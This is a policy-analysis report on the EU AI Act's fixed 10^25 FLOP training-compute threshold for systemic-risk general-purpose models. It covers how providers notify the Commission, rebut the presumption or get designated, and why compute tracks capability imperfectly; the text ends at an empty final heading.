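# Contesting and reinterpreting the fixed compute thresholds of the EU AI Act

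## The fixed numbers in the AI Act and the ways to adjust them

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages up to 2028. One of its chapters covers general-purpose AI models, the large models on which companies build chatbots, coding assistants and many other products. The chapter classifies these models largely by one threshold. If training a model took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the law presumes that it is one of the "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk" (systemic-risk models, for short). Its provider, the company that develops it and puts it on the EU market, then takes on extra safety duties.

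The presumption is rebuttable, so a provider can try to show that it does not hold for its model. The European Commission, the EU's executive body and the sole enforcer of this chapter, has also published guidelines on how to count the operations and which models are general-purpose. Rebuttals and guidelines can both change which providers have the extra duties without changing the number in the law. This flexibility might keep the law from going out of date, but it might also make the law's reach hard to predict or leave it to be settled privately between companies and the regulator.

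### Training compute and general-purpose models

A floating-point operation (FLOP) is one arithmetic step, such as a multiplication, on numbers in the format that computers use for fractions and for very large or small quantities. The legal definition, on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, is a little broader, covering any "mathematical operation or assignment" involving such numbers. To train a model, a developer runs a great deal of data through it and repeatedly adjusts its parameters, the numeric values that determine its output. Training compute is the total number of operations this takes. People often confuse it with a chip's speed, which is measured in operations per second.

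*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives a worked example. An Nvidia A100, a chip made for AI work, can perform 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. At that rate, reaching 10^25 FLOP would take roughly 53,000 chip-weeks, which is 1,000 chips running for about a year or 10,000 running for a little over five weeks. A real run would take longer because chips fall short of their rated speed in practice. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, a Q&A from early 2025, put the cost of training at this scale at tens of millions of euros.

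The Act defines a general-purpose AI model without using a number. Such a model "displays significant generality", does a wide range of different tasks well, and can serve as a component in many kinds of software. The definition excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A large language model easily meets the definition, but a model that can only transcribe speech does not, however much computation went into it. Because "significant generality" is hard to check, the Commission added a much lower compute figure, 10^23 FLOP, as a first indication of which models qualify.

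Legislators were concerned with capability when they created the systemic-risk class, but they based the threshold on training compute, partly because developers can estimate it in advance. Nobody can test a model's capabilities before it exists or count its users before release. A developer does, however, have to reserve the chips and the budget before a large training run begins. The legislators noted in recital 112, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the front of the Act, that providers can know before training is complete whether their model will cross the threshold. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which build on this point, providers should estimate their total compute before the main training run starts and notify the Commission within two weeks if the estimate is above 10^25. If it is below, they should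 keep tracking the total as training continues.

Heim and Koessler add several practical advantages. Compute is easy to calculate, outside parties such as cloud companies can verify it, and it tracks spending, so a threshold leaves out small developers. A developer also can't easily evade the limit by training with less compute, since the resulting model will usually be less capable. They still call compute an imperfect proxy for risk and recommend it only as an initial filter to identify models that deserve a closer look. They think a regulator may attach precautionary duties to the filter, provided it can lift them later if they prove unnecessary, which is roughly how a rebuttable presumption works.

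### Article 51 and what follows from it

Article 51 of the Act, which the European Commission's *Article 51* page reproduces in full, sets out two ways a model can be classified as having systemic risk. Under Article 51(1)(a), a model qualifies if it has "high impact capabilities", evaluated with appropriate technical tools, including indicators and benchmarks. Under Article 51(1)(b), a model qualifies if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent to that level. The Commission can make this decision, called a designation, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. It must consider the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act, which include the number of users and the model's access to tools.

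The 10^25 figure in Article 51(2) is part of the capability route to classification. If training a model took more than 10^25 FLOP, the law presumes that the model has high-impact capabilities, and the model is classified on that basis. The number stands in for a judgement about capability that would otherwise need tests and agreed benchmarks, and was never meant to define danger.

That judgement is relative, because under Article 3(64) a model has high-impact capabilities if it is at least as capable as "the most advanced" general-purpose models. Article 3(65) defines systemic risk as a risk specific to such capabilities. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, through the model's reach or through actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and it must be able to spread at scale along the value chain. The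 European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) gives examples: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, offensive cyber operations and harmful manipulation.

Article 51 is awkward because it pairs a concept that shifts whenever somebody releases a better model with a number that does not change with it. Heim and Koessler estimated that the training compute of leading models had grown about fourfold a year since 2010, which means tenfold growth in about 20 months. A threshold that covers only the handful of most advanced models in one year will, a few years later, also cover models that are far less advanced than the leading ones.

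The presumption that models at or above the 10^25 FLOP threshold have high-impact capabilities does not legally establish that models below it lack them. In practice, though, compute is almost the only basis for classifying a model by its capabilities. According to the European Commission's guidelines, until a delegated act supplements the benchmarks, a provider must notify only when its model reaches the compute threshold or when it modifies an existing model with high-impact capabilities heavily enough. For a new model below the threshold, designation is the realistic route to being classified as a model with systemic risk.

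Membership matters because of the duties attached to it. Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of its training content. For systemic-risk models, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* lists four further duties:

- evaluating the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave;
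- assessing and mitigating systemic risks at EU level, including risks that stem from the model's development;
- tracking serious incidents and possible corrective measures, and reporting them without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models;
- adequate cybersecurity for the model and for the physical infrastructure it runs on.

The Act exempts many open-source developers from the documentation duties, but they lose that exemption if their model enters the class.

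The European Commission's *Article 101* text caps fines at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or EUR 15 million, whichever is higher. For providers with a turnover below EUR 500 million, the cap is the fixed sum, which could exceed a small developer's annual revenue. The same cap applies to all providers of general-purpose models, inside and outside the systemic-risk class, but systemic-risk providers have more obligations, and more expensive ones. The Commission can fine only intentional or negligent infringements, and the Court of Justice of the European Union can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

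### Three ways to change who is covered

The most direct way to adjust the compute threshold is to change the number. Ordinarily, only the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, can amend an EU law, on a proposal from the Commission. The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* list the compute threshold as one of the exceptions. Article 51(3) lets the Commission amend it by delegated act, a binding measure that changes parts of a law within limits set by the legislature. Either Parliament or the Council can veto the measure before it takes effect. The new figure applies to every provider, and anyone can read it in the law.

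Under Article 51(3), the Commission "shall" adopt delegated acts "when necessary" for the thresholds to reflect the state of the art, in light of developments such as better algorithms or more efficient hardware. This obliges the Commission to act, but how strong the obligation is depends on who judges necessity, and in the first instance the Commission does. The article allows the thresholds to be raised or lowered. Heim and Koessler point out that better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, because developers can reach a given capability with less compute. Evidence that models just above the threshold pose little risk would be a reason to raise it, as would cheaper computing, which brings smaller companies into scope. The Commission could also keep the 10^25 threshold and supplement it, for example with a capability benchmark or a second threshold. Recital 111 (artificialintelligenceact.eu)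 provides a standard for any such choice, which is that thresholds should be strong predictors of a model's generality, its capabilities and the associated systemic risk.

A rebuttal applies to one model at a time. Under Article 52(2), a provider that notifies the Commission may argue that its model, "exceptionally" and because of its specific characteristics, presents no systemic risk. If the Commission agrees, that model is no longer classified as having systemic risk. A competitor's model trained with the same compute remains classified that way unless the competitor successfully argues its own case.

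Guidelines can specify which computation counts towards the threshold, and this can decide whether the presumption applies to a model near it. Article 51(2) refers to "the cumulative amount of computation" used for training, but further rules are needed to say what that amount includes. Suppose a developer spends 9 × 10^24 FLOP on pre-training, the long first phase in which a model acquires its general abilities, and then fine-tunes the model by training it further on selected material. Heim and Koessler reported in 2024 that fine-tuning usually added around 1% to the pre-training total, and about 14% in the largest case they knew of, leaving aside one small robotics model. Adding 1% brings the total to 9.1 × 10^24, which is below the threshold of 10^25, while adding 14% brings it to just under 1.03 × 10^25, so the presumption applies. If fine-tuning did not count, the model would stay below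 the threshold in both cases. Heim and Koessler preferred that narrower count, whereas recital 111 includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data as well as pre-training.

Rebuttals and guidelines are soft in the sense that they can change the Act's coverage without changing the figure in Article 51(2). The word can mislead about their effects, however. An accepted rebuttal is a formal decision that ends the extra duties for that model. The guidelines do not bind providers, but the Commission has stated that it will base its enforcement on them, so companies have good reason to follow them.

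### The number in December 2026

The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* page gives three dates for this part of the Act. The duties, including the duty to notify the Commission of systemic-risk models, have applied since 2 August 2025. The Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, when its enforcement powers, including the power to fine, took effect. Providers of models that were already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

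Pressure to change the systemic-risk threshold began before the duties took effect. In January 2025, the French government asked for an update by that August (Bertuzzi and Comte, 2025, *EU threshold for AI models with 'systemic risk' needs reviewing, France urges*). By July, Germany had joined France in pushing for a higher figure to ease the burden on local firms. Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*). The Commission planned to brief the member states on 18 September 2025 and preferred to handle the matter separately from its wider effort to simplify EU digital law.

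That effort produced the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments to the AI Act that the Commission proposed in November 2025. Euronews (2025) reported that CCIA, a lobby group whose members include Amazon, Apple and Google, immediately complained that the proposal missed the chance to raise what it called the "outdated compute threshold". The final law did not raise it either. Parliament adopted the Omnibus on 16 June 2026 and the Council on 29 June, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. The Commission's consolidated text of 27 July 2026 marks the passages that the Omnibus added or amended. Neither Article 51 nor the procedure for notification, rebuttal and designation on the European Commission's *Article 52* page is marked.

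A delegated act remained possible throughout. *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) reported that an internal Commission note from February 2026 listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities. *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the same note lowered the priority of the criteria for designating systemic-risk models. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that in April the Commission had still not committed to an update, although observers expected tens of models to pass the 10^25 threshold within months. No proposed or adopted delegated act on the threshold had come to light by early December 2026.

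The Commission is therefore enforcing the original figure. A provider whose model exceeds it but is far less capable than the leading models cannot count on the Commission raising the threshold, and must argue its own case to leave the class.

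## When training compute is a poor sign of capability

A provider in that position has encountered one of the two errors of a fixed compute threshold: it covers models that are no longer among the most advanced, and it misses capable models trained with less compute. The first error explains most of the pressure for a higher threshold and for rebuttals. Companies say less about the second because those that benefit from it have no reason to complain.

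### Old models above the line

Once a model passes a training-compute threshold, it stays above it however outdated it becomes, because its training compute never goes down. According to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, the first model to pass 10^25 FLOP was GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines results from 38 benchmarks, or standard tests, to place 179 models on a single capability scale. GPT-4 scored 1.60 and GPT-5, released in 2025, scored 2.65. The leading models had been gaining about 0.55 points a year, so GPT-4 was about two years of progress behind GPT-5.

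Developers rarely publish their training compute, so outsiders have to estimate it. To find models trained with large amounts of compute, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, searches leading companies' recent releases, the top of benchmark rankings and the most-downloaded large models on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. By April 2025 it had found about 30 publicly available models above 10^25 FLOP, two of them above 10^26.

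Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, used Epoch AI's data to forecast the number of frontier AI models through 2028. They assumed that the total compute used for AI would grow about 4.1-fold a year, and that 40% of it would go into training released models, falling to 30% from 2027. They then divided the training compute among models of different sizes in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. In 2023, for instance, models within a factor of ten of the largest one used about 90% of all training compute. They filled each size class with randomly drawn models until its compute ran out, and repeated this 1,000 times. When applied to 2020–2023, the method produced ranges that contained every observed count, though it rests on only a few years of data.

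The table below gives their median forecasts, with 90% intervals in brackets. The third column is approximate because it is the difference between consecutive years' medians.

| Year | Models above 10^25 FLOP by year's end | New that year | Released that year within a factor of ten of the largest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 22 | 14 |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 32 | 15 |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 40 | 16 |
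| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 48 | 15 |

The last two columns show the first error growing. In 2025, most new models above the threshold used more than a tenth of the largest model's training compute. By 2028, fewer than a third would, and the rest would still enter the systemic-risk class.

These forecasts may be higher or lower than the number of models the AI Act will cover. Some of the models will never reach the EU market, and Kumar and Manning were unsure whether image and video generators would count as general-purpose. The forecasts could also be too low, because Epoch AI's database lists only notable models and the forecasts leave out companies that take on duties by modifying somebody else's model.

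A relative threshold would avoid the growth in the number of covered models. If the law covered every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used for the largest, Kumar and Manning expect it would capture a steady 14 to 16 new models a year. It would also fit the Act's relative definition of high-impact capabilities better than a fixed number does. But a developer could no longer work out from its own plans alone whether its next model would be covered. It would also need to know the size of its competitors' largest training runs, which they mostly keep secret.

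### How fast the compute behind a capability falls

The second error arises because developers keep finding ways to get the same result with less computation, a trend that was well documented before the Act existed. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, found that matching a well-known 2012 image-recognition result took 44 times less computation by 2019, so the amount needed halved about every 16 months.

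For language models Ho and colleagues offer a more recent figure. On their scale, a model's expected score on a benchmark depends on the gap between the model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty, both of which they estimate from 1,324 test results. They then relate capability C to training compute F with a simple equation:

C = k log F + b

Here k is how much capability a developer gains by using more compute with the same methods, and b is the quality of the methods. To separate the two, Ho and colleagues first estimated k within three families of Meta's Llama models, because the models in each family share a training recipe and differ mainly in size. They used the average, 0.168, to calculate b for other models, and found that b rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable ones. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell each year by a factor of exp(0.297 / 0.168),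 or about 6.

At that rate, a capability that required 10^25 FLOP requires about 1.7 × 10^24 a year later and 2.8 × 10^23 after two years. The 1,000 A100 chips from the earlier example would then need about ten days instead of a year.

The sixfold figure is very uncertain. Two of the Llama families give four- to fivefold gains and the third gives twentyfold, and the full range runs from no improvement at all to 50-fold. When Ho and colleagues followed the models with the best methods instead of the most capable models, they got about ninefold. An older estimate from Epoch AI, quoted in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), has the compute requirement halving every eight months, or a little under threefold a year. At the other extreme is MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which tracks the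 cheapest model to reach each capability level. The choice matters a great deal after two years:

| Estimate | Fall in compute per year | Cost after two years of a capability that took 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown, image recognition | 1.7× | 3.5 × 10^24 |
| Epoch AI, older estimate | 2.8× | 1.3 × 10^24 |
| Ho and colleagues, most capable models | 6× | 2.8 × 10^23 |
| Ho and colleagues, best methods | 9× | 1.2 × 10^23 |
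| MIRI, cheapest model at each level | 60× | 2.8 × 10^21 |

I would treat the last row as an upper bound.

Developers often tune newer models to popular benchmarks, which makes them look more capable for their compute than they are. The middle rows may also overstate the savings because some improvements help large training runs more than small ones. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites experiments in which the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, needed about 6 times less compute than its predecessor at 10^15 FLOP and about 28 times less at 10^17. Ho and colleagues assume the same rate of improvement at every scale because they lacked the data to test whether it varies.

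Under the AI Act, high-impact capabilities are those of the most advanced models. A model trained with 2.8 × 10^23 FLOP in 2026 may match the best models of 2024, but the best models of 2026 are much better. The falling compute needed for a given capability therefore doesn't by itself put a model with high-impact capabilities below the 10^25 FLOP threshold. A developer would have to match the current leaders with less compute than that, either because its methods are well ahead of theirs or because they train with little more than 10^25 FLOP themselves. The conclusion is different for someone worried about a fixed level of danger, such as useful help with a biological weapon, because reaching that level takes less compute every year, whatever the leading models can do.

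### The Claude models below 10^26

In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most Claude models released that year had used less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier. Kaplan also wrote that public estimates have typically been too high. The figure includes post-training, according to a social media clarification reported in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026).

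A reply to that post shows how outside estimates go wrong. Vladimir Nesov, a forum member who publishes such estimates, had put the Claude Opus 4 models at about 3 × 10^26 FLOP. He had to guess the size of the model, the number format and how fully the chips were used. After the disclosure he revised several of these guesses and halved the amount of hardware he assumed. An error of this size would not bring a model estimated at 3 × 10^26 below the EU's threshold of 10^25, but it could easily do so for one estimated at 2 × 10^25. Counts of models above the threshold are therefore least reliable for the models closest to it.

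Kaplan's statement does not show that any leading model falls below the EU threshold of 10^25, because the 10^26 figure comes from SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, and is ten times higher. A Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), gives the views of Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, who said that a threshold of 10^26 alone could miss capable models. Since June 2026 the company has recommended 10^25 for large developers. McCandlish expected the lower figure to bring more Claude models under regulation and perhaps to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors. That expectation makes sense only if several Claude models lie between the two figures, where the EU's presumption already applies.

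The margin is small, though. With efficiency improving sixfold a year, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP to train would take 10^25 about 15 months later. A developer that stopped increasing its training compute could stay in that range and still improve its models through better methods, and one with a large enough lead in efficiency could go below it.

### Capability from other sources

Kaplan attributes much of the recent progress to better algorithms. Three techniques in particular weaken the link between training compute and capability.

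In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks such as mathematics problems, and training strengthens whatever led to the successful attempts. Its effect is clear when two models predict text equally well after pre-training. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) points out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 were about equal by that measure but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet were also nearly identical after pre-training and scored 130, 133 and 140, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). The scores come from Anthropic's internal index, and the test settings varied between models, so small differences mean little.

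A full count of training compute includes reinforcement learning, but a FLOP used there can add much more capability than a FLOP used in pre-training. Two models with the same total may therefore differ widely in capability, and a model trained with less compute can even be the more capable one. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* lists a September 2025 analysis which concluded that GPT-5 had used less training compute than GPT-4.5, because OpenAI had focused on the later training stages of a smaller model. Yet GPT-5 scored 2.65 on the scale of Ho and colleagues, while GPT-4.5 scored 2.09, a difference of about a year's progress. Epoch AI did not expect GPT-6 to repeat the pattern.

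Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Suppose a developer spends 5 × 10^25 FLOP on a large model and then 5 × 10^24 on a small one that learns from it. The small model's own training is below the threshold, although much of its ability comes from computation spent on the large one. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their efficiency estimate for this reason. How much of the larger model's computation counts toward the smaller model's total depends on the Commission's counting rules.

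A model can become more capable in practice after its provider has finished counting training compute, because the count leaves out computation at the time of use. A reasoning model writes out long intermediate steps before it answers, and usually does better on hard problems when it can write more. Producing one token, a word or part of a word, takes roughly two operations per parameter. A model with 100 billion parameters that writes 50,000 tokens of reasoning uses about 10^16 FLOP, a billionth of the threshold. Thousands of such attempts at one problem would still use far less compute than the training run. They are also getting cheaper. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach et al., 2025) found that the price of a given level of benchmark performance had fallen five- to tenfold a year.

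These techniques also weaken Heim and Koessler's argument that a compute limit is hard to evade. Distillation and extra computation when the model is used let a developer recover some of the capability it loses by training with less compute. Kaplan similarly argues that limits on pre-training would encourage companies to get more out of reinforcement learning.

### Why keep compute as a first filter

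Training compute is still useful as a sign of capability. In the equation above, ten times more compute with the same methods adds about 0.39 points of capability, around two-thirds of a year's progress at the frontier. Leading models gained 0.55 points each year, roughly 0.30 from better methods and about 0.25 from larger training runs. A model trained with 10^22 FLOP is very unlikely to be among the most advanced, so a regulator can rule it out without testing it.

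Heim and Koessler's case for compute as an initial filter depends on this kind of sorting. Kumar and Manning accept the argument but point out that regulators will have a growing number of models to examine, so they will need more staff, lighter duties for the less risky models, or a narrower scope.

For a filter of this kind, missing a model that should be reviewed is a more serious error than catching one unnecessarily. A model caught unnecessarily can be exempted after review, but a model the filter misses may never be reviewed at all. This favours a low threshold combined with a workable exemption process. It also explains how Anthropic can hold that compute is a poor measure of capability and still recommend a threshold of 10^25.

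The obvious replacements also have problems. Benchmarks often become too easy within months or years, and the results depend on how the tester sets up the model. Pre-training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, leaves out reinforcement learning. It can also fall faster without a matching speed-up in capability. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that OpenAI's loss had been falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than in the years before, but Radar Digital reports that capability scores did not speed up to the same degree. Anthropic's proposal combines several measures, including tests of the finished model and access for independent evaluators. This combination would probably track risk better than a FLOP count, but a developer could not do most of it before training begins.

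### Which error a rebuttal can correct

A rebuttal can only remove a model from the systemic-risk class. It may therefore help the provider of an outdated or narrowly capable model above 10^25 FLOP, if the provider can meet the legal test. It cannot add a capable model below the threshold, whose provider has no presumption to rebut and no reason to want one. Rules on what compute counts can move a model over the threshold if it is already close, but a model at 2.8 × 10^23 FLOP would need its total to rise 36-fold to reach it. To include such a model, the Commission would have to designate it or lower the threshold for everyone.

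A provider that wants to leave the class will give the Commission evidence that its model is weaker than its compute suggests. The Commission is less likely to see evidence that a model is stronger than its compute suggests, because the company that holds most of it would take on duties by sharing it. McCandlish acknowledged that even Anthropic's limited disclosure put the company at a competitive disadvantage.

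The higher threshold that France and Germany have sought would exempt outdated models from the presumption without case-by-case arguments, but it would also exempt current models trained with the same compute. If the EU raised the threshold to 10^26 FLOP, the presumption would no longer cover most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. Rebuttals are slower and harder to predict, but they let the Commission lift the presumption for an outdated model while keeping it for a leading one trained with the same compute.

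## How a provider contests systemic-risk status

Article 52 of the Act sets out how a provider can contest systemic-risk status, and section 2.3 of the Commission's guidelines supplies much of the practical detail. The article also covers the opposite situation, in which the Commission wants to add a model to the systemic-risk class and must justify doing so.

### The estimate and the notice

The procedure begins when the provider estimates the model's total compute, before the main training run. Under Article 52(1), the provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks after the model meets the threshold or it "becomes known that it will be met". In its guidelines, the Commission asks providers to notify it once they can reasonably foresee that their model is reasonably likely to pass 10^25 FLOP.

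Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets procedural rules for enforcing the Act, such periods start on the first working day after the event. A company that finishes its estimate on Friday 5 February 2027 would therefore have two weeks from Monday 8 February.

The legislators explain in a recital, reproduced in Mishcon's *Recital 112*, that such early notice lets the AI Office anticipate new systemic-risk models and lets providers start working with the office early. They were especially concerned about open-source models, because compliance measures may be harder to put in place after a model is released and other people have downloaded it.

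A provider whose first estimate is below the threshold may still have to notify later. Suppose a company releases a model developed with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, then plans an update with another 2 × 10^24 FLOP of reinforcement learning. Under the guidelines, further development by the same provider counts as part of the same model, so the total will be 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. The company must notify once it knows the update will take the model over the threshold, even if the model has been on the market for months.

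The notice can be brief. The Commission asks for the estimated compute in FLOP to two significant figures and a description of how the provider estimated it, including any approximations. A reported 1.4 × 10^25 therefore stands for anything between 1.35 × 10^25 and 1.45 × 10^25. Providers file through EU SEND, which the Commission uses to keep such documents confidential.

### The arguments and the decision

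Under Article 52(2), a provider that disputes the classification may present "sufficiently substantiated arguments" with its notice. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the provider can argue either that its model does not match the most advanced models or that the model presents no systemic risk for some other reason.

The provider must submit its arguments with the notice, so it has to prepare them early. If it notifies before training, it has no finished model to test and must rely on forecasts, for example by extrapolating from smaller training runs. The company in the example above is better placed because it can test the released model and only has to predict the effect of the update. Article 52 does not expressly allow a provider to send a bare notice first and the arguments months later, when better evidence is available. The Commission could still consider late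 evidence, but a provider cannot count on that.

The Commission then accepts or rejects the arguments. If it intends to reject them, the guidelines entitle the provider to see a draft of the decision, respond before the Commission adopts it, and access the file, subject to confidentiality and business secrecy. These rights come from Article 41 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which guarantees good administration. The Commission must give reasons for its decision in either case.

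Providers facing a fine have much more precise rights. Under the implementing regulation, they get at least 21 days to answer the Commission's preliminary findings, in up to 50 pages excluding annexes. They also receive the documents mentioned in the findings, with confidential passages removed. Their outside lawyers and technical experts can usually see the full documents, provided they do not share them with the company.

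The regulation has no matching rules for decisions under Article 52, so a provider does not know in advance how long it will have to answer a draft rejection. A general provision gives it some protection by requiring the Commission to consider the right to be heard whenever it sets a time limit under the Act. The provider can also ask for an extension.

Access to the file could matter a great deal in these cases. To decide whether a model is among the most advanced, the Commission has to compare it with competitors' models, about which it may hold confidential information. Outside experts could normally check such a comparison for the provider in a fine case, but in a case under Article 52 the Commission would have to decide for itself how much to disclose.

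Article 52 also sets no deadline for the Commission's decision, although the provider must notify within two weeks. The article attaches no consequence to a failure to respond, so the provider's arguments do not succeed by default. Article 41 of the Charter entitles the provider to an answer within a reasonable time, but this gives it no fixed date to plan around.

### The duties before and after a decision

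Filing arguments does not suspend the duties of a systemic-risk provider, so a slow decision can burden a company even if its arguments succeed. Suppose a company plans to use 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP at a steady rate over 100 days and files its notice and arguments before it starts. The model passes 10^25 FLOP on about day 71, and under the guidelines' wording the duties begin then. If the Commission accepts the arguments on day 50, the duties never begin. If it accepts them on day 200, the company has had to evaluate the model, assess its risks and secure it for about 130 days. It would also have had to start preparing before day 71, because proper security takes time to set up.

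If the Commission rejects the challenge, it confirms that the model has belonged to the class since it met the condition, which in the example was day 71. A company that knowingly ignored its duties while waiting for the decision would have been in breach the whole time, and the Commission could fine it.

The rules on acceptance are harder to find. Article 52(3) spells out only what happens when the Commission rejects the arguments. Article 52(2) implies that they can also succeed, because it allows a provider to show that its model "should not be classified" as having systemic risk, but the Act does not set out what follows. The Commission filled the gap in its guidelines:

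- The extra duties end when the provider is informed of the decision. Any earlier duties stand.
- The provider must notify the Commission again if the facts behind the decision change substantially, or if it emerges that the information was substantially incomplete, incorrect or misleading.
- In either case, the Commission may replace the acceptance with a rejection, and the model enters the class.
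- The Commission may also designate the model later under the separate procedure described below.

The model remains a general-purpose model throughout, so the ordinary duties on documentation, copyright and training data continue.

A provider could dispute the first of these terms. If it has shown that its model never had high-impact capabilities, it could argue that the model never met the condition in Article 51 and that the extra duties never applied. However, the wording of Article 52(2) favours the Commission, because it describes a model that "meets that requirement" but should still stay out of the class. The Commission's reading also has a practical justification. If accepting a provider's arguments cancelled its earlier duties, the provider would be tempted to ignore those duties while waiting for a decision.

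The duty to notify again will matter most for models that keep changing after release. A provider that successfully contests systemic-risk status by citing modest benchmark scores may have to notify the Commission again after a successful round of reinforcement learning, even if the FLOP total has barely increased. The guidelines do not define a "substantial" change, so the provider has to judge whether the improvement is large enough to require notification.

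It is also unclear when a reversal takes effect. The Commission writes that the model "becomes" a systemic-risk model, which suggests that the duties start with the new decision. But an ordinary rejection applies from the moment the model met the condition, and the Commission might want the same effect if a provider had misled it. The answer may depend on the terms of each acceptance decision, which, unlike the guidelines, binds the provider it is addressed to.

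### Designation by the Commission

Models below the compute threshold enter the systemic-risk class mainly through designation. The Commission can start this process on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel.

The panel has 60 members, whom the Commission appointed on 1 June 2026, and can adopt an alert by simple majority (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, 2026). According to Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap*, the Commission had planned to rely on these alerts between August 2025 and August 2026, when it would gain its full powers. The panel did not exist for the first ten months of that period.

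The European Commission's *Article 90* allows the panel to issue an alert if it suspects that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or meets the conditions of Article 51. The alert must state the facts and the panel's reasons, and identify a contact at the provider. Article 52(4) mentions only the first ground as a basis for designation, but this hardly restricts the Commission, since it can designate a model without an alert.

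An alert does not require the Commission to act. After informing the AI Board, which represents the member states, the Commission may demand documents from the provider or evaluate the model. If at least a third of its members agree, the panel can also ask the Commission to request information from a provider, but the AI Office may refuse.

To designate a model, the Commission must find that its capabilities or impact are equivalent to the high-impact level. Annex XIII, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists seven criteria that it has to take into account:

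- the number of parameters;
- the quality or size of the training data;
- the training compute, which the Commission can also infer from the estimated cost, duration or energy use of training;
- the kinds of input and output, including specialised ones such as biological sequences;
- benchmark results and other evaluations, including the model's autonomy and its access to tools;
- its impact on the EU market through its reach;
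- the number of registered end-users.

The Commission presumes that a model's reach gives it a high impact once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. This presumption settles only one of the seven criteria in Annex XIII. A small model built into popular office software could pass 10,000 business users within days and still be far from the most advanced. *Recital 111* calls for an overall assessment, but Annex XIII sets no weights or minimum scores. The Commission can refine the criteria by delegated act, but it lowered the priority of that work in its plans for 2026.

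*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk (2025)* argues that the Commission must establish both that a model has high-impact capabilities and that it presents a systemic risk as Article 3(65) defines it. On that reading, strong benchmark results alone could not justify a designation. The opposing argument is that Article 51(1) classifies a model as having systemic risk as soon as it meets either of two conditions, and neither mentions a separate proof of risk.

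Designation could also apply to some specialised models. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk (2026)* proposes designating ESM3, a protein model that does not meet the guidelines' criterion for general-purpose models.

The Commission may also designate a systemic-risk model under Article 52(1) if the provider failed to give the required notice and the Commission learns of the model by other means. It is more likely to find such models now that its enforcement powers have taken effect. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests to general-purpose model providers on 24 August 2026. The office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers.

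When the Commission designates a model based on Annex XIII, the duties begin once it has informed the provider. But when it designates a model because the provider failed to notify it, the duties apply retroactively from the moment the model met the condition, and the Commission can fine the provider for that failure.

A provider whose model the Commission designated under Annex XIII can ask for a reassessment after six months. The request must give "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since the decision. The provider might show that several newer models have overtaken its own, or that it has withdrawn the tools that made the model risky. A better version of an argument it could have made at the start would not qualify. The Commission must take the request into account, but Article 52(5) says only that it "may" reassess the model. If the Commission reassesses the model and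 maintains the designation, the provider must wait another six months before asking again.

### Who carries the burden

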